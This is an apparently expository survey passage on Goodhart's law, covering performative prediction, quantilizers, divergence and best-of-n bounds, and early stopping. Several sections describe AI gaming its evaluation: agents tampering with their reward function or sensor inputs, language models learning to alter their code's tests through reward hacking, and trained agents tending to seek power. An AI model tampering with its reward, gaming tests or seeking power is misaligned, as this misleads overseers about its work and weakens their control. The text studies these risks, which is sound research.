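A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces, so retraining would not change it.

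One of their examples uses a biased coin, but it can be restated with pupils. Suppose pupils fall into a stronger group (X = 1) and a weaker group (X = −1). A school forecasts each pupil's chance of graduating as ½ + θX. Teachers then favour pupils with good forecasts, so the actual chance is ½ + 0.1X + 0.3θX.

| Model | θ | Forecast for weaker pupils | Their actual chance | Average squared error |
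|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone used forecasts | 0.100 | 40% | 37% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 25% | 32.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model has the lowest error but is far too pessimistic about the weaker pupils. Its forecasts push their chances of graduating further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. If the school wants to help weaker pupils graduate, prediction error is a harmful proxy, even though the school measures it on the right data. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which school districts use such forecasts to give extra help to pupils at risk of not graduating. A forecast is then a success if it proves wrong because the help worked.

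Retraining moves θ from 0.1 to 0.13, then to 0.139, and eventually to the stable value of 0.143. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in θ, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

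Under similar conditions, every stable model is also within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how quickly the loss changes with the data. A model within this distance can still perform badly. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), where ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

Strategic classification is a special case in which D(θ) consists of people's features after they have responded to the rule. Perdomo and colleagues need only a limit on the size of the overall response, not a model of people's costs. Their results depend more on the learner than Miller and colleagues' theorem does. The main result assumes that each retraining finds the exact minimum, and a separate theorem covers single steps of gradient descent. Both require the loss to be strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters,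 which is not generally true of neural networks.

### A recommender that changes its user

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm that changes its user's tastes. Each recommendation xₜ is a number, and the user has an intrinsic preference p = 0.2. Past recommendations pull the current preference towards themselves:

pₜ = (ap + x₁ + … + xₜ)/(a + t)

A smaller a means that the user is more easily influenced. After each recommendation, the user asks for a higher or a lower number, and the algorithm moves by ω/t in that direction. The step size ω is the only difference between the algorithms. Satisfaction over 100 rounds is the sum of

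1/(0.00001 + (pₜ − xₜ)²)

The goal uses the user's true value, a = 5. The proxy uses a = 50, so it greatly underestimates how much the recommendations will change the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω, and the correlation between goal and proxy was 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had ω = 0.19 and a goal score of 986. The best available goal score was 56,539, at ω = 0.31.

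These figures do not seem to follow from the published equations. The update rule divides by zero if it starts at t = 0. If it starts at t = 1 with a recommendation of 0, the second recommendation alone adds about 2,400 to the goal score when ω = 0.19, and no later round can reduce the total. The satisfaction formula also favours extreme scores, since an exact match scores 100,000 and a miss by 0.1 only about 100. This may help explain why the discrepancy appeared heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

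The example's structure is still useful. The designer selects among algorithms, and each algorithm then acts as a controller that changes the user. A test on a fixed set of past users would miss this change even if the algorithm never learned from new data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang express the difference by defining the proxy as average performance on the test data and the goal as average performance on the data that the deployed algorithm produces, much as Perdomo and colleagues do. But the goal in the simulation measures satisfaction according to tastes that the algorithm has already altered, so a designer who cared about the user's original preference would need a different goal.

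### Agents that alter their own evaluation

An agent may also be able to intervene in the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A robot that rewrites the rule for calculating its reward is tampering with the function. The household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower would be tampering with the inputs if it stood there for that purpose.

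They analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also show an agent's decisions and what it is trying to maximize. They use the diagrams to help determine when tampering is an instrumental goal, something the agent pursues because it leads to more reward. They also describe design principles that remove this incentive for both kinds of tampering. For example, an agent that evaluates every plan with its present reward function gains nothing from replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards. It could still gain from feeding the present function false inputs, so preventing that requires a separate safeguard.

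When an agent can tamper with its score, how the earlier theorems apply also depends on how the proxy is defined. If the proxy is the score that the system records, the results about maximization cover tampering, because an option that alters the record can maximize the proxy and still have low true value. If the proxy is what an intact sensor would have recorded, the same option may score poorly. A proof that this proxy is safe to maximize would not protect against an agent that maximizes the recorded score.

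## Guarantees when optimization is limited

Optimizing a proxy may do little harm, even when maximizing it would be disastrous, if the optimizer stays close to a base distribution in which disasters are rare. How close it must stay depends on how distance is measured and on what is known about the proxy's errors.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks actions by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. If the base distribution describes how people act, a 0.1-quantilizer samples from the best-scoring tenth of what people might do.

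No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(x) that is never negative,

E_P[c] = Σ P(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (Q(x)/q)c(x) = E_Q[c]/q

The cost function can be unknown, as long as its average under the base distribution is small. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. The guarantee must cover even a cost that falls on only one option, so no option can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score under that cap by raising the best-scoring options to it until the probabilities sum to 1.

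In the example with altered answer sheets, the test overstates learning by 20 months at 1% of schools, or by 0.2 months on average across all schools. Suppose the ministry knows this average and that the test never understates learning. It can then guarantee that average learning is at least the average score minus 0.2/q months.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average test score | Most it can overstate learning | Guaranteed learning |
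|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Here the guaranteed figures are also the actual ones, because all the schools with altered sheets are at the top of the ranking.

The bound guarantees nothing when the base distribution is too dangerous for the chosen q. If one base action in a million causes a disaster, the probability that a 0.01-quantilizer causes one is at most 1 in 10,000. If one base action in 50 does, the bound on that probability is 200%. Ambitious tasks are also a problem because they require a very small q. If the base distribution would accomplish something only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about a billionth to do it reliably, and expected harm may then be about a billion times higher than under the base distribution.

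Repeated choices can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose harm requires a particular combination of actions on ten successive days. An agent that quantilizes each day separately with q = 0.1 can make that combination 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the total harm is instead the sum of each day's harm, its expected value increases by a factor of at most 10.

MIRI also discusses an agent that settles for any good enough result. Such an agent might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get such a result. A quantilizer avoids this if building a maximizer is rare enough in its base distribution.

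Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the proxy can also understate the goal. If it overstates the goal by k on average under the base distribution, and never understates it by more than c, the guarantee becomes

E_P[G] ≥ E_P[M] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

The last term appears because understatements can offset overstatements in the average. If the ministry's test could understate learning by up to one month, keeping the top fifth guarantees only 4.6 months, less than the 7.1 months from picking schools at random. If the understatement has no limit but the overstatement does, either imitating the base distribution or maximizing fully gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

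Carey tested quantilizers on three games, with recorded human play as the base distribution. In all three, they beat the systems that maximized the proxy. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers tested were only approximations, because they were neural networks trained on the best recorded games.

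### Two bounds on the error

A more general approach limits the distance between P and Q and asks how much the average discrepancy ξ can change. The first bound, the inequality behind Russo and Zou's result on selection bias, uses KL divergence. Suppose ξ is sub-Gaussian under the base distribution with scale σ, so its variance proxy is σ². Then

|E_P[ξ] − E_Q[ξ]| ≤ σ√(2D(P‖Q))

To prove it, let z be ξ minus its base average, and let R be the distribution obtained by reweighting Q in proportion to e^(tz), for some t > 0. Since D(P‖R) cannot be negative,

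t E_P[z] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(tz)] ≤ D(P‖Q) + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2D(P‖Q))/σ gives the bound. The same argument with −z covers the other direction.

The second bound uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared change in relative probability:

χ²(P‖Q) = E_Q[(P(x)/Q(x) − 1)²]

If ξ has a finite variance under Q, then

|E_P[ξ] − E_Q[ξ]| ≤ √(χ²(P‖Q) × Var_Q(ξ))

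This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the change in the average equals E_Q[(P/Q − 1)z]. The table shows both bounds for an optimizer that keeps a top fraction of the base distribution.

| Fraction kept | KL divergence (nats) | Bound for sub-Gaussian error, in units of σ | Chi-squared divergence | Bound for finite variance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.69 | 1.18 | 1 | 1.00 |
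| One sixteenth | 2.77 | 2.35 | 15 | 3.87 |
| One hundredth | 4.61 | 3.03 | 99 | 9.95 |
| One millionth | 13.8 | 5.26 | 999,999 | 1,000 |

The second bound grows much faster because it requires much weaker assumptions. It is exact when the error takes one value in the top fraction and another everywhere else, as with the altered answer sheets. In that case the error has a standard deviation of 1.99 months, and keeping the top hundredth raises its average by 9.95 times that, or 19.8 months. Its sub-Gaussian scale is about 6.5 months, more than three times its standard deviation, so the first bound is no better here.

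The first proof fails for heavy tails because the average of e^(tz) is infinite. KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of P/Q, which is why it stays so small in Kwa and colleagues' construction, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself.

The power-law noise in the earlier school example exceeds x months with probability 1/(1 + x)³ and has a standard deviation of 0.87 months. Moving 0.1% of the probability to errors above 999 months raises the average error by 1.5 months. The KL divergence is 0.013 nats, which would allow a change of at most 0.14 months if the noise were normal with the same standard deviation. The chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, which gives a bound of 27 months, well above the actual increase. Moving a millionth of the probability to errors above a million months also raises the average error by 1.5 months, but the KL divergence falls to 0.00003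 nats and the chi-squared divergence rises to about a million. The chi-squared bound requires a finite variance, so it fails for a power law with an exponent of 2 or less.

Chi-squared divergence can also distinguish between optimizers with the same KL divergence. In the schools example, best-of-4 and the Boltzmann optimizer both have a KL divergence of 0.56 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are 1.2 and 4.8, respectively. The Boltzmann optimizer lowered average learning and raised the average error by 4.33 months, close to its limit of 4.36.

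### From correlation to a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the second bound into a guarantee for their correlated proxies. Let g and m be the goal and proxy rewards, each shifted and rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. If their correlation is r, then

m = rg + √(1 − r²) u

where u also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with g. A new policy π can raise the average of u by at most √χ², so

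E_π[g] ≥ (E_π[m] − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and action, using discounted visit counts rescaled to add up to one. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the goal must improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 0.8 standard deviations, the goal rises by at least 0.40 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues find the worst goal consistent with a given correlation and obtain a stronger bound:

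E_π[g] ≥ r E_π[m] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E_π[m]²)

This bound is tighter because it counts the shift in m as part of the available divergence, which leaves less for other shifts. In the same example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.40 to 0.46. Both bounds turn positive at the same point, though, so they guarantee improvement for the same policies.

These bounds can fail to certify real improvements. For the schools, r is 0.24, and best-of-4 raises the proxy by 0.89 standard deviations. The bounds require a rise of 1.05, so they do not certify best-of-4, although it raises learning by a month. The same selection could have made things worse for some other goal with the same correlation. A better guarantee is possible when errors are one-sided, meaning here that the score never understates learning. Best-of-n makes no option more than n times as likely, so best-of-4 can raise the average overstatement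 from 0.2 months to at most 0.8. Since the average score under best-of-4 is 8.9, average learning must be at least 8.1 months, a month more than under the base distribution.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this theory in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The "actions" penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, and the "visits" penalty compares their visit counts.

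| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

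The two kinds of penalty are the same for the language model because each answer counts as a single action. They differ greatly in the insulin simulation, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has action probabilities close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no form of penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on the goal.

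The advantage of chi-squared over KL is mostly smaller, and in the pandemic simulation a KL penalty on state visits alone did best, at −10.24. All these figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which would be hard to find without measuring the goal. The training method also estimates the divergence with a neural network, so the theorem's guarantee applies only as far as that estimate is accurate.

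Liu and colleagues trained policies to optimize worst-case return, and report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method achieved in all the environments they tried. Their policies also had higher average rewards and less variation over a large range of correlations.

### Regret bounds for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling limits optimization through the number of draws. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound its regret, which is how much lower its expected goal is than that of some better comparison policy π*. Their bound depends on two quantities:

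- ε² is the average squared discrepancy over answers from the base distribution.
- C is the average of π*(x)/Q(x) over answers from π*, which equals 1 + χ²(π*‖Q). If 10% of the base model's answers are correct and π* picks at random among those, C is 10.

They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about ¼ε√C for every goal and proxy with that error. For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and R, the regret is at most a constant times

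RC log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term covers the risk that none of the n answers is as good as one from π*, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term covers errors in the proxy. Since no answer becomes more than n times as likely, the average squared error grows by at most a factor of n, and the average error is at most ε√n.

Drawing more answers therefore increases the downside, while the benefit grows slowly. In a Gaussian model, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that even a selector with access to the true rewards would gain only the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Going from 10 to 1,000 answers raises this limit from 1.54 to 3.24 but multiplies ε√n by ten.

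With the best choice of n, the regret bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the proxy's typical error 1,000 times smaller improves this guarantee only about 100-fold, while the best possible guarantee would improve 1,000-fold. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n has regret this large. Best-of-n comes close to the best possible guarantee when π* makes no answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the model being sampled does, as in the example with correct answers.

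Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, approximately gives each answer the probability

P(x) = Q(x) × max(0, (M(x) − λ)/β)

This distribution maximizes the average proxy score minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. The method first draws n answers to estimate λ, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It then draws new answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. An answer's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, whereas under a KL penalty the weight grows exponentially with the score.

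With the right β, the method reaches the best possible regret up to a constant. Once n is large enough, further draws do not weaken the guarantee, because β rather than n limits the optimization. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the method's accuracy did not fall. However, choosing the right β requires either knowing ε and C or tuning β by experiment.

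Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, report that well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the chi-squared method in practice, on either quality or number of samples. They measure success by win rate, the probability that an answer is better than one from the base model, with ties counting half, and the proxy's error by how often it ranks two of the base model's answers differently from the goal. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant they propose. Best-of-n can still fail when n is too large. Their variant penalizes probability that exceeds a fixed multiple of the base probability, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

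Win rate does not measure how bad a losing answer is. A system that gives a slightly better answer 95% of the time and a disastrous one 5% of the time has a win rate of 95%. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ranking error does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward. Their result is better suited to tasks such as creative writing, where people can compare answers but cannot score them on a meaningful scale, than to tasks with rare and serious failures.

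Adding random noise to the proxy scores can also limit optimization. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add noise from a Gumbel distribution with scale s before picking the highest score, originally to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. As n grows, this approaches exponential reweighting with k = 1/s. If the proxy's errors are normal, the regret is at most a constant times

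sC + ε²/s + ε√C

plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Setting s = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, which matches the best possible rate. The vanishing term can take a long time to vanish, because the required n grows exponentially with R/s. For R = 5 and s = 1, Jain and colleagues estimate that it takes more than about 10,000 answers. Normal errors are essential to the argument, since exponential reweighting has no such protection against heavy tails.

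### Why the goal rises and then falls

The guarantees so far limit where the optimizer ends up, while *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the route it takes. The paper treats each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. As in the hackability proof, the goal and the proxy each have a fixed direction of steepest increase.

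Suppose an optimizer starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It first travels in a straight line, and the goal rises too if the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is less than 90 degrees. When the optimizer reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, in the allowed direction closest to the proxy's. Moving in that direction may lower the goal.

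In a small example, an agent acts once and chooses between three outcomes, A, B and C. These are worth 6, 10 and 0 under the goal, and 10, 8 and 0 under the proxy. The visit counts are the probabilities of the three outcomes, so the polytope is a triangle.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Edge of the triangle | 56% | 44% | 0% | 9.1 | 7.8 |
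| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 6.0 |

At first, the agent moves probability from C to both A and B, which raises the goal. Once C has no probability left, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving probability from B to A, and the goal falls.

The proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance never rises along such a path, and it drops at each bend. Karwowski and colleagues use these drops to decide when to stop optimizing. Suppose the goal's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the goal's. The goal might therefore fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently, once cos φ < sin θ. They stop when the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate.

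In the example, θ is 34 degrees and the steepest rate is 7.48, so the threshold is 4.22. The first segment climbs at 7.48 and the second at only 1.41. The rule stops the agent at the edge, where the goal is highest along this path.

The same caution can prevent useful optimization. If the goal had been identical to the proxy but the designer had still allowed for an angle of 34 degrees, the agent would have stopped at 9.1 instead of continuing to 10. Across 30,400 data points from experiments on small gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may stop the agent too late and give no protection.

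Unlike the divergence bounds, this account assumes a particular kind of optimization path. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow something like steepest ascent, but they do not prove this for neural networks. The rule gives the best worst-case stopping point only if the proxy's rate of increase keeps falling. If that rate dips and then recovers, the rule still prevents the true reward from falling but may stop optimization too soon.

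The underlying test compares any two policies, so it also works for an optimizer that jumps. A jump from the start straight to A raises the proxy by 4 over a distance of 0.82, a rate of 4.90. This passes the test, and the goal rises from 5.3 to 6.0. But the jump skips the edge of the triangle, where the optimizer could have stopped with the goal at 7.8.

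## Whether results about perfect maximizers apply to bounded learners

Many theorems about bad maxima and omitted attributes describe an optimizer that reaches the highest proxy score or gets ever closer to it. A real learner may instead settle well below the maximum, or approach it too slowly to get there in any practical amount of training. Training may also produce a system that pursues something other than the proxy, in which case the location of the proxy's maximum is a poor guide to its behaviour.

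### One bad setting in a million

Suppose the trains on the railway with 20 switches crash only if every train turns. The goal's value is 0 at that setting and 0.5 at each of the other 2²⁰ − 1 settings. The proxy wrongly scores the crash as 1, so an exact maximizer always chooses the setting that causes it.

An optimizer that tries a thousand random settings and keeps the best finds the crash in about one run in a thousand. It needs about 727,000 samples to have an even chance of finding it. That takes eight days if each evaluation takes a second, and about 2,000 years if each takes a day. Every additional switch doubles the time.

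A search could start at a random setting, try each switch once and keep only changes that raise the score. It would need 21 evaluations, and its chance of causing a crash would depend on the proxy's scores at all the other settings.

| Proxy score away from the crash | Best of 21 random settings | One switch at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.5, plus 0.002 for each train that turns | 1 in 50,000 | Always |
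| 0.5, plus 0.002 for each train that goes straight | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 524,000 |

All three proxies are within 0.04 of the goal at every setting except the crash, so they would pass an accuracy test that tolerates errors of 0.05. The second proxy has a slight slope that leads the search to the crash from any starting point, while the third has a slope that leads away from the crash, and the search is safer than random sampling.

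The second and third proxies have almost the same distribution of scores and errors. They differ in which settings are neighbours, which a theorem that uses only the base distribution does not account for. The number of evaluations a search uses also does not determine its optimization strength, measured as KL divergence from the base distribution. Causing the crash every time corresponds to a divergence of 13.9 nats. With the second proxy, the search achieves this in 21 evaluations, while keeping the best of 21 random settings gives at most 2.1 nats.

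### Gradient descent and random sampling

Garrabrant often pictures n bits of optimization as sampling 2ⁿ options and keeping the best. In *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*, Garrabrant asks whether this picture fits local search. The worry is that human approval may be a good guide to human values when people look through many sampled plans, but a bad one when a local search has optimized the plans for approval.

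Garrabrant proposes an experiment to compare the average goal score of options found by random sampling with that of options found by random sampling followed by local search. The experiment compares options with the same proxy score, because local search usually reaches higher proxy scores and a difference between the groups might otherwise only reflect stronger optimization.

Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague compared random sampling with gradient search, using small neural networks as the goal and the proxy. They trained the proxy network to match the goal at 50 points. They then scored a million random points before and after 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. At a given proxy score, the points after gradient search mostly had lower goal scores. But when they trained the proxy to match the goal's slope at the sampled points instead of its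 value, gradient search did better than random sampling. Ten pairs of tiny networks show that both results are possible, but not which is more common in practice.

Slopes matter because a gradient search never compares distant options. If the proxy M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, the proxy's slope is the sum of the other two slopes. A reply in the same discussion points out that if those two slopes are uncorrelated, the proxy's slope still correlates with the goal's. For example, if the discrepancy's slopes are typically three times as large as the goal's, the correlation is 1/√10, or 0.32. A small step that raises the proxy then still tends to raise the goal. The reply adds that if the discrepancy has many narrow peaks with broad bases, a gradient search will probably climb one of them, while random sampling rarely hits one.

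A proxy can have accurate values and misleading slopes. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, with G(x) = x and

M(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The proxy is always within 0.01 of the goal, so maximizing it exactly gives a goal value within 0.02 of the maximum. But the proxy has a small peak about every 0.006. A gradient search that starts at 0.3 and takes very small steps stops at the nearest peak, where the goal is still about 0.3. Both guarantees and predictions of disaster that assume exact maximization can therefore fail for a bounded learner.

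The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2022 compared two ways of optimizing language-model answers for the same learned reward. They measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a different curve to each method:

- Best-of-n: true reward gained = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true reward gained = d(α − β log d)

α and β were fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also used much more divergence for similar changes in reward. The harm from optimization therefore depends on more than the goal, the proxy and the divergence.

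### Training that misses its objective

*Take Goodhart Seriously* gives a name to the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective: the objective satisfaction assumption. The paper argues that this assumption practically always fails, even when the objective is exactly what the designer wants. It divides the shortfall into three parts:

1. Approximation error: the best model of the chosen type is worse than the best possible function.
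2. Estimation error: the model that best fits the training data is worse on new data than the best model of that type.
3. Optimization error: training stops before it finds the model that best fits the training data.

Estimation error can change what a system learns to do. A vision model trained on ordinary photographs of insects may learn to associate leaves with insects, then fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. Identifying insects by the leaves around them fit the training data as well as identifying them by their own features, so training did not favor the right rule.

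The paper states that none of the three errors can be negative, but the optimization error can be. Suppose the best possible classifier makes mistakes on 2% of new images and the best network of the chosen size on 3%. The network that fits the training data best makes mistakes on 8%, and a network from a shorter training run on 5%. The approximation error is then 1 point, the estimation error 5 and the optimization error −3. Their sum still cannot be negative. Early stopping often helps because falling short of the maximum on the training data can bring a model closer to what its designers want.

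According to the paper, these errors add to the discrepancy between the developer's goal and the trained system. It then applies the results on tails and concludes that developers should limit optimization, since nobody can know in advance when further optimization will start to lower the goal's value. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but the tail results describe ever stronger selection, and a large optimization error is a sign that training has not gone that far. The errors that make a discrepancy more likely therefore also make the limiting theorems less directly applicable. The paper also treats a decline in the goal's value as the plausible default, although a discrepancy that is independent of the goal cannot push the average value below its starting level.

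### What a trained system pursues

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) mention Turner's argument that capable reinforcement learning need not produce agents that optimize reward. The argument concerns methods such as policy gradient, which make rewarded actions more likely in similar situations even if the network has no representation of reward.

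If the household robot never enters the shower during training, its sensor never short-circuits there, so no update makes standing in the shower more likely. Training instead strengthens whatever led the robot to bake cakes. Even if the robot later finds out how the sensor works, it may still prefer baking. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose reward without cakes over cakes without reward. A theorem about exact maximization of the sensor reading would wrongly predict that the robot stands in the shower.

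Turner also argues against designs in which an agent searches for the plan that its own evaluator rates highest. If a planner considers every possible plan and carries out the one that a model of human judgement rates highest, it is likely to choose a plan that the model rates far too highly. Turner would prefer an agent that cares about the result itself and uses evaluations only to compare the few plans it thinks of. Here Turner accepts the results about bad maxima and treats maximization as a design choice to avoid. In the railway example, an agent that compares ten random settings causes a crash only about once in 100,000 attempts. But real agents do not think of plans at random, and an agent that keeps improving its best plan in small steps may reach the crash if each step toward it gets a higher rating.

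One reply to Turner is that training favours behaviour that raises the score, regardless of the agent's goals. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an incorrect one that the verifier accepts. An update can therefore raise the reward while making correct answers less common, if accepted incorrect answers increase by more. A language model that has never reasoned about reward can still learn to alter the tests for its code if it sometimes does so by chance and this raises its score.

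The simple policy-gradient rule given earlier can show how long this takes. Suppose a model either works honestly, for an average reward of r, or hacks, for a reward of 1. If it starts by hacking with probability p, less than one half, the time until it hacks half the time is

T = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / (2(1 − r))

For a small p, this is roughly 1/(2p(1 − r)).

| Initial hacking probability | Average reward for honest work | Time until half of answers are hacks |
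|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 541 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 2²⁰ | 0.5 | about 1,049,000 |

The model in the second row starts with half as much hacking as the one in the first, but hacking takes over sooner because honest work earns less reward. In the last row, hacking takes over only after a million units of time. If p is exactly zero, it never does. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for behaviour that a system never tries during training, and the reply for behaviour that it tries often.

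Whether a learner seeks reward also depends on the algorithm. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a planner that predicts the reward of each possible action sequence and carries out the best one. Language models raise a different problem because their pretraining text discusses rewards and reward hacking, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. Turner now accepts this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default.

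Some of the disagreement comes from the term "reward hacking". The post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training strengthens bad behaviour that scores well, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. A model that copies the expected test outputs into its program might be an example of either or both, and neither requires the model to have reward as a goal. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the training reward is the proxy in the theorems. In task gaming, there may be no reward while the model is working, so an analyst has to choose a proxy, such as the tests the model can see.

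Training could also produce a system that does its own optimizing. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may represent goals internally and search its model of the world for ways to achieve them. The training process would then optimize for reward, while the trained agent pursued a different, internal goal. Even if training were far too limited for a theorem about exact maximization to apply to it, the agent might search well enough for the theorem to apply to the agent, with its internal goal taking the place of the proxy.

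### A tendency that does not require maximization

Turner and Tadepalli prove a result about power-seeking that covers many imperfect decision-makers. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where the player can either die immediately by running into a ghost or survive and end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. An exact maximizer chooses death in the two where death is worth 10, and survival in the other four.

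A much weaker optimizer has at least as strong a tendency to survive. A Boltzmann optimizer with k = 0.05 that starts from equal probabilities survives 58% of the time even when death is worth 10, so in all six orders it is more likely to survive than to die.

In the general result, θ is a parameter that influences a decision, such as a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli consider all the versions of θ that result from rearranging its values, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. A decision-making process is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n rearrangements with two properties:

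- Each one turns any version of θ that makes A more likely than B into a version that makes B more likely than A.
- They never produce the same version twice, whether from the same starting version or from different ones.

The theorem is that at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A, because each version that favours A leads to n different versions that favour B, and no two versions that favour A share any of them. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because the value of death can be swapped with that of the cherry or the apple. The process does not need to maximize anything, but it must respond to the parameter in the required way or already favour B. A player that always runs into the ghost does not meet this condition.

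Whether a learning algorithm meets this requirement depends partly on how capable it is. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with few rewards, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it collect a sword from another room. If an algorithm that could explore further stayed in the first room because a key was worth more than a sword, swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect algorithms that explore well, such as Go-Explore, to be more retargetable than DQN. They also speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that keep their options open and seek power.

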